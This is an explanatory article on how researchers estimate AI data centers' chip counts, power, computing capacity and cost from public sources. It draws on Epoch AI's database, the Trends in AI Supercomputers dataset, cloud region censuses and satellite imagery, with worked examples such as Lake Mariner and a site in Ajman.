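# How researchers measure AI data centers and computing capacity from public sources

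## What researchers estimate: chips, power and computing capacity

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings close together, that houses computers for training and running AI systems. Companies now spend tens of billions of dollars on single sites, but they rarely publish how many chips a site holds or how much power it can draw. Researchers therefore estimate these figures from satellite images, permits, company accounts, press reports, tenders and trade records that anyone can lawfully obtain, either free or for a fee. They call this open-source research, meaning research that uses public information, which is unrelated to open-source software.

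### What an AI data center contains

The most expensive part of the site is its AI chips, processors that specialize in the arithmetic behind AI. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Operators mount them in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that does no AI work.

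All of that power turns into heat. Liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat into the air. A substation connects the site to the grid, and some sites also burn natural gas in their own power plants. Rows of diesel generators provide backup power if the main supply fails. Much of this equipment has to be outdoors, which is one reason outsiders can study data centers.

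Which buildings count as one data center is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the most detailed free database of these sites, groups buildings together if they run AI chips, share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and are close to each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart).

### The facts outsiders want

For each site, researchers want to know the location, who owns the chips and who uses them, the type and number of chips, the power supply, the cost and the opening date. Some of these are much harder to find than others. Of the 96 sites in its database, Epoch AI has a street address for 82, a chip owner for 86 and a user for only 71. It marks each owner and user as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and each chip count as a company disclosure or its own estimate.

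Ownership is confusing because many companies can be involved in one site. TeraWulf runs Lake Mariner, a campus at a former coal plant on the New York shore of Lake Ontario, and also mines bitcoin there. Fluidstack, a cloud company, leases data center space from TeraWulf, and Google has guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease payments, according to *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements, Including Data Campus Expansion* (2025), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised Fluidstack. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) lists another company, AI XPV Platform, as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as the "likely" user. The same buildings could therefore appear in a headline as "Anthropic's data center", after the chip user, and in a list of data center landlords under TeraWulf.

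### Power

Two different quantities go by the name of a data center's "power". IT power is the peak electrical power available to the computing equipment alone: servers, network and storage. Total facility power adds cooling, power conversion, lighting and other overhead at peak. The ratio between them is the peak PUE:

**total facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is usually the energy a facility uses over some period, often a year, divided by the energy its computers use. Peak PUE is the same ratio for power capacity, and tends to be slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is evidence for another value. Across the 96 sites it covers, Epoch AI estimates 15.1 gigawatts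 (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

It is easy to confuse a facility's total power with the power that reaches its computers, and the error can be large. If a "one-gigawatt data center" has a gigawatt of total facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4, only about 714 megawatts (MW) reach the computers. Companies often don't say which figure they mean. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, built a dataset of about 500 systems and found that owners had no standard way of reporting power, so some figures might cover only the computing load and others the whole facility.

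A researcher who knows the chips can calculate the IT power:

**IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead**

Server power per chip is one chip's share of the server's total power, including that of ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead factor, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Product specifications often give only the power of the bare chip, so another factor is needed to estimate server power. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the bare chip's power by 1.74 to account for both the rest of the server and the computing equipment outside it.

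These factors are judgments, and other researchers choose differently. Pilz and colleagues multiplied chip power by 2.03 for every type of chip but used a PUE of only 1.10 for 2025, so their estimate of total facility power is 2.23 times the power of the bare chips. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.09 times chip power for a hyperscaler and 2.44 times for anyone else. The totals are fairly close, but the two methods' estimates of IT power for the same chips would differ by 17%.

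Researchers more often use the formula in reverse. They first estimate a site's power, commonly from the cooling equipment outside, then divide to get the number of chips.

### Computing capacity

Computing capacity is the peak rate at which the installed chips could calculate, whether or not anyone is using them. Since chips differ so much, researchers convert them all into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). A site's capacity in H100e is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic:

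**H100e = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵**

The divisor is the peak rate of one H100. Epoch AI halves the figure on Nvidia's data sheet because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the listed rate but that most AI work does not use. Reported chip counts can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so a report of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 B200s or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, it usually means 50,000.

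The number of bits matters because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. When Google introduced its seventh-generation TPU in 2025, it said that a full cluster of 9,216 chips had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's top-ranked supercomputer. The ratio means very little because, as Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* pointed out, Google had used an 8-bit figure for its own chips and a 64-bit figure for El Capitan.

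Even an accurate H100e figure measures only peak arithmetic performance, not the memory and networking that large training runs also depend on. Sites also rank differently by H100e than by power. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has the most IT power in Epoch AI's database, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 MW, but more computing capacity, 1,112,000 H100e, because its chips do more calculation per watt.

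Cost follows from power by a rule of thumb:

**capital cost ≈ $38 billion × gigawatts of IT power**

About $26 billion of this pays for servers and networking, and $12 billion for land, buildings, power and cooling equipment, and labor. Epoch AI applies the same rate to every chip type, reasoning that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time. The rate doesn't account for local wages, tax breaks or private discounts. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a higher rate of $44 billion per gigawatt of "server power". If that meant the AI servers alone, dividing by the 1.14 overhead gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and most of the apparent price cut comes from the change of unit.

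### A worked example: Lake Mariner

On October 31, 2026, Epoch AI raised its figures for the part of Lake Mariner that Anthropic probably uses, according to its changelog, *AI data centers updates*. The number of Google TPU v7 chips went from 25,100 to 125,600, IT power from 42 to 210 MW, computing capacity from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e, and cost from $1.6 billion to $8.0 billion. The formulas above reproduce all these figures.

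*Computing capacity.* Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each chip. That is 2.33 times the H100's 1,979 trillion, so 125,600 chips come to about 293,000 H100e.

Dividing 210 MW by 125,600 chips gives 1.67 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Dividing that by the factor of 1.74 to remove the other equipment gives 0.96 kilowatts for the chip alone. Google does not publish this number, but XPU.pub, a site that analyzes processors, inferred about 1 kilowatt from Google's statement that 9,216 chips need nearly 10 MW. The two estimates are close, but Epoch AI may have started from the same statement, so they may not be independent.

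*Cost.* 0.210 GW × $38 billion = $7.98 billion.

The entry's four numbers are not separate pieces of evidence, because once Epoch AI has settled on the power and the type of chip, it calculates the rest. An earlier version of the same record shows how much the estimate of computing capacity depends on the chip. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026), dated July 15, listed the building due to open in October at 168 MW and about 396,000 H100e. By August 24, Epoch AI had cut the building's computing capacity by 41%, to about 234,000 H100e, because it now assumed chips that do less calculation per watt. It still listed the building's power as 168 MW and its cost as $6.4 billion.

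Epoch AI also changed which buildings it counted as part of the site. Its July record included two buildings that Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, leases on the campus. Removing them lowered the recorded operating IT power from 100 MW to 42 MW, although nothing had been shut down.

### Planned, built and in use

Epoch AI had already listed the October figures in August, with the same date, as a forecast. The forecast drew on TeraWulf's statement in February that the building would have power by the third quarter of the year. Satellite images from late July showed the building mostly complete, with workers still installing backup generators. Epoch AI generates its changelog automatically from the database, so the October 31 entry may record only that the forecast date had arrived, and it does not prove that anyone saw 125,600 chips running.

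Forecasts of this kind slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to pass 1 GW of total facility power in July 2026. Epoch AI's changelog listed the site at 618 MW of IT power on October 28, 2026, and at 824 MW on November 1. Its records imply a peak PUE of about 1.4 for Abilene, which puts total power at roughly 865 MW and 1,150 MW on those dates, so the site passed 1 GW three to four months late. That is a decent forecast for a construction project of this size, but the delay is a good reason to exclude planned capacity from totals of existing capacity, especially since companies tend to announce the final size of a campus years before the last building opens.

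Estimates of computing capacity give an upper limit on what a company uses, and little information about how heavily it uses its chips on a given day. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption at these sites is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Chips that are running also calculate below their peak rate because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Pilz and colleagues assumed that training runs achieve 40% of peak on average. On that assumption, Lake Mariner's 293,000 H100e would deliver as much computation in training as about 117,000 H100s running at their theoretical peak.

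### Who makes these estimates, and why they have to

Epoch AI appears so often here because it publishes its formulas and data, but many others work in this field. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is by Konstantin Pilz of Georgetown University and colleagues at Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that has long tracked nuclear weapons from public sources, also studies AI data centers. Journalists find sites that researchers have missed. The New York Times, for example, first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. Residents' groups find the permits for projects near their homes. SemiAnalysis and The Information sell access to databases of AI sites, and Omdia tracks chip shipments, but Pilz and colleagues note that such paid services usually do not disclose their methods and sources, which makes their figures hard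 to check.

Researchers have to infer which chips are in which building, because no public register records this. The closest equivalent is the Top500, a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers published twice a year since 1993, but it is a poor guide to AI computing capacity.

First, entry to the Top500 is voluntary. To enter, a company must take its machine off paying work to run the test and reveal to competitors what hardware it has. Most cloud companies see little point in doing so. Some public institutions also stay out. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories and the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois as examples.

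Second, the test is a poor measure of AI performance. Entrants solve a large system of linear equations, and TOP500's call for participation (2026) requires them to use 64-bit arithmetic throughout, whereas AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score similarly on the test, but according to figures from Pilz and colleagues, Eagle is nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic because it has AI chips and Fugaku has none.

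The current list shows both problems. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced in June that a machine in Shenzhen with no AI chips had taken first place. This was a surprise because Chinese owners had stopped submitting systems in 2022, but TOP500 (2026) reported no other big Chinese system in November. Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a major cloud company. Its 8-bit rate converts to about 14,700 H100e, a twentieth of the estimate for Lake Mariner, which is not on the list.

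### Site estimates and supply-side estimates

The estimates described so far are site estimates, which researchers build from evidence about one data center. Researchers can also make a supply-side estimate, which derives a total from chip production, sales or company revenue. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported one in January 2026. Epoch AI had concluded from financial reports and analysts' estimates that the world's AI chips exceeded 15 million H100e and needed over 10 GW of power. A supply-side estimate includes chips at sites that nobody has found, but it cannot show where the chips are or whether their owners have plugged them in. A site estimate shows where chips are and sometimes whether they are plugged in, but only for that site. Comparing the two kinds of estimate gives a rough idea of how much the site researchers are missing.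 Two months before that report, the 13 American sites that Epoch AI then tracked added up to about 2.5 million H100e. The comparison is useful only if the two estimates are independent, and it is easy to use one as evidence for the other. Epoch AI uses sales data to guess which chips a site holds, and uses its analysis of xAI's sites to estimate how many chips xAI owns. To avoid circular reasoning, it relies only on the parts of the ownership data that do not come from its own site estimates.

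## Announcements and press reports: building a catalog of AI sites

Most researchers start looking for AI sites in press releases, blog posts, news stories and lists of supercomputers. The best-documented catalog built this way is the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Pilz and colleagues compiled it in early 2025, and Epoch AI now maintains it under the name "GPU clusters". They found hundreds of systems, but estimated that they had missed at least 80% of the world's AI computing capacity.

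### From 20,000 web pages to 825 entries

Pilz and colleagues defined an AI supercomputer as a group of AI chips on one continuous campus, with at least 1% of the computing capacity of the world's leading system at the time it opened. The minimum rises as the leading system grows, and by March 2025 it was about 2,000 H100e. They rejected other boundaries. Counting each building separately would split machines that span several buildings. A fixed radius, such as two miles, requires exact locations, which they usually didn't have. Counting any chips that can train a model together, however far apart, requires details of the network that companies almost never publish.

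To find candidates, the researchers divided the period from January 2019 to March 2025 into 12-day windows and ran the same nine Google searches for each. The search phrases included "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster", and a program collected up to 160 results per window. Short windows make it harder for a few famous machines to dominate the results. The researchers also searched by country and year, with phrases such as "Albania AI supercomputer".

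These searches returned more than 20,000 web pages. The team had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, extract the name of every AI supercomputer on each page, along with the number and type of chips if the page gave them. After removing duplicates, they had about 2,500 candidates. They used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more sources on each one, then checked the candidates by hand and kept those that met the definition. An Epoch AI employee checked more than 500 entries a second time, concentrating on outliers, most of the Chinese systems, and machines that were very large for their time.

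The team filled some gaps from other sources. Top500 entries usually give the total number of processor cores in a machine's AI chips, so the team divided that total by the number of cores in each chip to get a chip count. They tested this method on machines whose chip counts they already knew. They also used benchmark results, a marketplace for renting GPUs and Epoch AI's records of large training runs. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong, using methods the team keeps private.

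Each entry has a status (such as existing or planned), a certainty label, and where possible a quotation from the source and an archived copy of the page. Epoch AI gives the example of Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee. The quoted source describes 9,408 computing nodes with four AMD chips each, and a note shows the calculation of the total, 37,632 chips. The entry is labeled "Confirmed" because the details come from an official government website.

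Few entries are this complete. Owners had reported the power of only 15% of the systems, so Pilz and colleagues calculated the rest from the chips. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), researchers explain such estimates in a note and lower the certainty label where the evidence is weak. To account for the rest of the server and the network, Epoch AI now multiplies chip power by 1.82 instead of the paper's 2.03, which lowers every calculated power figure by 10%.

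### From 825 entries to 470

The full dataset had 825 entries, but Pilz and colleagues used only 470 of them in their analysis. They removed the others in this order:

| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Too small, or otherwise outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate of another entry | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly on a single campus | 36 | 598 |
| Certainty lower than "Likely" | 15 | 583 |
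| Planned, not yet operating | 113 | 470 |

Excluding planned systems changes the totals most. Those systems would have contained about 920,000 H100s, more than the 830,000 H100s and H200s in all the systems already running. Including every entry in the spreadsheet would have more than doubled the count of these chips.

The team marked an entry as a possible duplicate if they saw more than a 25% chance that it described a machine already in the dataset. Some of the 92 marked entries are therefore probably separate systems, and the team accepted a slight undercount to avoid counting the same chips twice. The analysis of growth uses far fewer than 470 entries, because only 57 systems ranked among the world's ten largest when they opened.

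### How much of the world's capacity it covers

Nobody has a complete list of AI systems to compare with. Pilz and colleagues instead compared their totals with outside estimates of chip production and of the number of chips that particular companies owned:

| Chips | In the dataset | Outside estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 830,000 | 2.5–4.5 million | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 234,000 | 1.5–3 million | 8–16% |
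| AMD MI300 | 72,000 | 400,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | 95,000 | over 4 million | under 4% |
| Meta's H100s | 149,000 | 350,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 118,000 | 475,000–855,000 | 14–25% |
| Google's H100s | 8,000 | 170,000 | 5% |
| Apple's H100s | 0 | 180,000 | 0% |

The H100 range is slightly high, since 830,000 chips out of 2.5–4.5 million is 18–33%. The dataset covered 9–13% of estimated production across all chip types, and 14–16% of the chips at eight large companies. A comparison with the market research firm IDC's estimate of China's total capacity gave 10–20%. From these results, the team estimated overall coverage at 10–20%.

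They also looked for the machines behind the 25 largest known training runs and found a confirmed or plausible match for 12. The team had used reports of training runs to build the dataset, which could easily have made this test circular, so they separately marked the three machines they knew of only from such reports.

The outside estimates are rough. The TPU figure is based on the assumption that Google made as many in 2024 as one report suggested for 2023. The Apple figure is reported server purchases multiplied by eight chips per server. For Microsoft, the team applied the company's estimated 19% share of Nvidia's revenue to the same 2.5–4.5 million H100s used in the production test, so an error in that production estimate would make both tests wrong. For Amazon's cloud division, the paper gives 10% in one place and 0% in another. The difference may come from a 20,000-chip announcement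 that the team left out because Amazon had not said whether the chips were on one campus.

Even so, bad estimates can't explain such large differences between companies. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to many customers, and a large installation is good advertising for the next sale. Cloud companies that rent out chips want customers to know what they have. In early 2025 Google used its TPUs only in its own data centers, and Apple did the same with its servers, so neither had much to gain from saying where they were. Meta doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it also built mainly for itself but has described some of its clusters in blog posts. Companies sometimes publicize their biggest machines to impress investors and the public. The search phrases may have added slightly to the bias, since they named three Nvidia chips and no TPUs.

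Because of this unevenness, the 10–20% figure is unreliable for estimating individual companies' capacity. Multiplying the dataset's total by five to ten gives a reasonable guess at world capacity in early 2025. But the same multiplication gives between 745,000 and 1.5 million H100s for Meta, when the public figure was 350,000. It gives at most 80,000 H100s for Google, less than half the outside estimate.

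### The 2025 growth trends, now out of date

Pilz and colleagues found that the computing capacity of the leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to March 2025, while their power and hardware cost doubled about every year. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, about 300 MW of power and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The United States had 75% of the capacity in the dataset and China had 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% to 80% in six years, and the true shift may have been larger, because governments are more open about their machines than companies are.

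More recent estimates suggest that relying on announcements distorted some of these results. The paper names a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s as the world's leading system in June 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100e by August 11 of that year, and that two more Google sites, in Omaha and New Albany, had over 50,000 each by the end of November. Epoch AI defines site boundaries more loosely than the paper did, which may explain part of the gap. But a search of announcements would miss in-house TPU sites like these.

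Growth has also been faster than the paper's trend implied. A simple extrapolation in the paper put the leading system at 500,000 H100e in June 2026 and 1 million in June 2027. In Epoch AI's newer data, the leading system's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio was the largest in late May 2026, with about 760,000 H100e, and Epoch AI expected at the time that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million by July 1.

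### Maps of data centers

Other open lists are built from map data instead of announcements. OpenStreetMap is a world map that volunteers draw and correct, and it includes data centers. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used it to build the *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas*, a national list that gives each facility's location, floor area, county and state. The laboratory is still checking the locations that came from volunteers.

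The atlas shows where data centers cluster, which helps with tasks such as planning power lines, but it is much less useful for measuring AI computing capacity. Floor area is a poor guide to capacity because AI racks use so much more power than ordinary ones, and the list doesn't distinguish a hall full of AI chips from a building that hosts company websites.

The public version that PNNL (2026) announced in January also displays growth projections. The U.S. Department of Energy's *IM3 Projected US Data Center Locations* explains that these come from a model that searches for feasible sites up to 2035, under four scenarios for electricity demand and five for how strongly existing markets attract new data centers. A projected location therefore does not mean that a company has announced plans to build there.

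Commercial directories such as Data Center Map and Baxtel combine permits, news stories and other public sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that such listings vary in completeness and accuracy. Their totals also depend heavily on whether they include data centers still in development. Seets and Radde of the Pew Research Center counted more than 3,000 operating data centers in the United States and more than 1,500 in development, so including both would make the total about 50% higher.

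### Reading the cloud companies' own menus

Customers who rent AI chips usually have to choose where their work will run, so cloud companies publish lists of the chips available in each "region", a group of connected data centers named after a nearby city. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used these lists to map AI computing by country in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). In October 2023, they went through the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and recorded whether a customer could rent any of five types of Nvidia chip in each region.

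They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. China had more of these regions than the United States, 27 against 22, but no Chinese region offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip. Eight American regions and one Dutch region offered it.

Cloud companies listed no H100s in China, but TIME pointed out that the country could still have some. One expert the researchers interviewed thought smuggled chips would probably go to private clusters, because a cloud company that openly rented them out could lose access to the chips Nvidia was still allowed to sell.

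The lists don't include quantities, which is a more serious weakness. A region with a few dozen H100s counts the same as one with 50,000. The researchers interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies, and none could or would give them numbers. The census also left out Google's TPUs and private clusters such as Meta's, which account for 149,000 H100s in the dataset from Pilz and colleagues.

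In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) extended the method to nine providers with about 70% of the world market. For each country, they examined how much AI computing is on its territory and the nationalities of the companies that own the data centers and supply the chips. They counted 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 24 of the countries had chips suitable for training AI models. American companies ran 87 of the regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The increase from 101 regions to 132 does not reliably measure growth, because the second study covered three more providers.

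The OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* adopted the approach for governments. The OECD has since automated it, with programs that query seven providers' systems for the chips on offer in each "availability zone", a smaller unit than a region. It sorts zones into tiers by the best chip available. Like the original study, the automated version can show that a type of chip is for rent in a country, and changes in the lists over time can show when a new type arrives. It still can't show how much computing capacity is there. The top tier includes both Nvidia's A40, an older graphics chip, and its much faster B300, so a zone with one A40 can be in the same tier as a zone with thousands of B300s.

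### Common errors in published figures

Some announcements give only vague quantities. In 2020, Amazon advertised clusters of "more than 4,000" A100s, and the cloud company Vultr later offered "thousands" of AMD's MI300X chips. These phrases give a minimum but no maximum. Pilz and colleagues made a reasonable estimate in these cases and explained it in a note. A researcher who copies "4,000" into a spreadsheet without the note records a minimum as if it were an exact count.

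Companies sometimes announce a system before customers can use it, and sometimes wait until months after switching it on. Epoch AI counts a cluster as existing only when it believes more than 80% of the chips are available. By default, it dates the opening to the first confirmation that the cluster was running, which is often a few months late. Satellite images can show when an announced date is too early. The Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with images of two sites, a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both.

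A catalog can count the same system more than once. One machine may appear under different companies' names, as at Lake Mariner. Upgrades can also cause double counting. Colossus opened with about 100,000 chips and grew to 200,000, so adding both announcements would give 300,000. Epoch AI creates a new entry when an upgrade raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips, and links it to the old one so that analysts can drop the earlier version. But the data behind its chart of record-holding sites include a duplicate entry, called "TEST for cooling quantities", whose dates and capacities are identical to those of Google's Omaha site. Adding up the whole column for May 2026 would count Omaha's 140,000 H100e twice.

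Announcements can be misread when their units are unclear. A count of Nvidia GB200s can be wrong by a factor of two if the reader confuses single chips with two-chip modules. Performance figures are even easier to misread. Suppose a company announces a cluster of H100s with a peak rate of 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, without further details. The cluster has about 1,000 chips if that is an 8-bit rate with sparsity, which doubles the peak rate, about 2,000 if it is an 8-bit rate without sparsity, and about 4,000 if it is a 16-bit rate without sparsity. Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese announcements often leave out the number of bits. Some also give one total for several campuses, or count racks instead of chips.

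In circular reporting, several sources can seem to confirm a figure when they all repeat the same original claim. The Decoder reported that only 32 countries have specialized AI data centers, and the NZ Herald gave the same number, but both got it from the Oxford researchers' study of nine cloud companies. Both articles also described the finding too broadly, because the researchers had counted countries where those companies rent out AI chips, which leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers.

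Automated searches make it easier to mistake repetition for confirmation, because a program that collects 20,000 pages will find many copies of a popular number. Researchers can avoid this by following each article's links and quotations back to the earliest source, and counting sources by where their information came from. Ten news stories about one press release count as one piece of evidence, and a satellite image of the site's cooling equipment would count as a second.

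## Satellite and aerial images: what can be seen of a data center

Satellite images let researchers check an announcement against what is on the ground. They are good evidence of what a company has built and when, rougher evidence of how much power a site can use, and very poor evidence of which chips are inside.

### Resolution, price and timing

Most of these images are electro-optical, meaning that a sensor records reflected sunlight to produce what looks like a photograph from above. Their resolution is the length of ground covered by one side of a pixel, so a smaller figure means a sharper image. One pixel at 10-meter resolution covers the same area as about 1,100 pixels at 30 centimeters. At Google's site in Omaha, Epoch AI found cooling towers with fans 5.5 meters across. Each fan would span about 18 pixels in a 30-centimeter image, but in a 10-meter image it would be smaller than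 one pixel and could not be made out.

| Resolution | What an analyst can make out | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Cleared land, new roads, large roofs | Sentinel-2 satellites, free |
| 50 cm | Substations, rows of generators, cooling towers | Commercial satellites |
| 30 cm or better | The number of fans on each cooling unit | The sharpest commercial satellites, and aircraft |

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 mission provides low-resolution images of a site roughly every three days, according to Epoch AI, although clouds spoil some of them. Researchers can often use these images to date when land was cleared or a roof was completed. For finer detail, they buy images from companies such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor, or use Google Earth, which is free but gives them no control over when the images are taken.

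A buyer can choose an image from the archive or "task" a satellite to take a new one. Archive images are easier to get and can show what a site looked like in the past, but only a new order lets the buyer choose the date, weather permitting. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and the cost of a recent high-resolution image between hundreds and several thousand dollars. High-resolution coverage of most sites is sporadic because frequent images are expensive. At $500 each, monthly images of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $576,000 a year.

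More satellites may ease the shortage. Planet Labs' *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026) describes a factory that will be able to build up to 60 of the company's 30-centimeter-class satellites a year. Planet Labs expects to finish the first one before the end of 2026.

### Telling an AI data center from a warehouse

From above, the main hall of a data center looks much like a warehouse, large, low and pale, with a flat roof. It can be distinguished by the equipment around it. Epoch AI looks for three features in combination.

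*Cooling equipment.* Most sites have rectangular cooling units with fans on top, around the hall or on its roof. Cooling towers have a few large fans, and air-cooled chillers have many small ones.

*Backup generators* stand in regular rows along the sides of the hall. They look like shipping containers and have no fans, and some have exhaust stacks.

In the United States, a data center's substation is usually an open gray slab with transformers, steel frames and cables on it. In China, the substation is often inside a building with cables coming out. The Federation of American Scientists notes that operators in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put theirs indoors.

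A warehouse of the same size has trucks and loading bays around its edges instead. No single feature is conclusive, since hospitals and hotels also have chillers, and a nearby substation may serve other customers. The amount of cooling relative to building size is a better clue. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a facility with about 10,000 H100s needs 10 MW of power but only about 2,000 square meters of building. Cooling towers serve 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters and 3% of smaller ones, so an array of them beside a small building is unusual.

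Epoch AI concentrates on cooling equipment because it is a very useful clue to a site's power, as its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The estimate depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got a power figure far too high for a building of that size.

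### Finding Amazon's buildings in Madison County

These features help most when a researcher already knows roughly where to look. Epoch AI had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, but had no address. Its researchers searched a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they saw buildings that could be data centers. Using a sharper image, they compared these buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The designs matched, which confirmed the find.

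The last step works because big cloud companies reuse their designs. It would be less helpful at a site such as Meta's Prometheus, which combines weatherproof tents, rented halls and Meta's usual buildings. Searches can also turn up other data centers nearby, as when Epoch AI's researchers found new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Prometheus in an Ohio business park. When the researchers can't find a building in published images, they look for a better address, often in a permit.

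The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone can find data centers from images alone, because the buildings are too generic. The Madison County search is consistent with that view, since the researchers had already used written sources to narrow the area from a country to a county and to learn whose buildings to look for.

### Dating construction

Once researchers know a data center's location, they can track its construction. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages: site clearing, planning of the halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning, when engineers test the site and bring it into service. Analysts can usually date a stage only to the interval between two images. If the roof is missing in an image from May 1 and complete in one from June 10, the builders finished it sometime in those 40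 days.

Images taken early in construction can show details that the roof later covers. For example, a sharp image of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders plan to install.

The final stage is the hardest to date because the roof hides the work of fitting out the halls. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is not in place by then, Epoch AI postpones the date until there is evidence of both. An opening date based on this rule is an estimate from a typical schedule, even if the database lists it beside milestones seen in images.

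### The Ajman site: announcements against images

The most detailed public comparison of a company's announcements with dated images covers a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a 100,000-square-meter facility there with 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. The Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction using free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

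| Date | Khazna's announcement | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | None | Two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units |
| October 14, 2024 | None | The outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground |
| October 15, 2024 | The project has "broken ground" | No image |
| November 16, 2024 | None | The dark strip is the start of a paved road |
| April 3, 2025 | None | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east |
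| April 21, 2025 | The "steel structures" are complete | No image |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | None | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark foundation layer |
| August 22, 2025 | None | Steel nearing completion, except at the eastern end |
| November 13, 2025 | None | Significant progress on the roof |

The first claim was accurate. Even at 10-meter resolution, a Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement shows that work had begun.

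Khazna's claim that the steel was complete looks wrong. Images from May and June show builders still working on the foundations more than a month after the press release, and the framing wasn't nearly finished until around August 22, four months after it. The foundations were also unfinished in the image from April 3, but that image alone can't prove the claim wrong, because it was taken 18 days before the press release and builders can put up a lot of steel in that time.

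The study notes that by "steel structures" Khazna may have meant something other than the metal framework visible on top of the foundations. The images show when that framework went up but don't show what the company meant, so the study's suggestion that the press release was "optimistic or strategically timed" is plausible but unproven.

The opening date slipped too. In October 2024, Khazna said the facility would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. Fifteen months from the announcement would have ended in January 2026, so the two dates are consistent only if Khazna was counting from the spring or early summer of 2024, about when the construction yards appear in the images. In April 2025, the company said the "initial project phase" would be complete in December 2026, at least 15 months after the original opening date.

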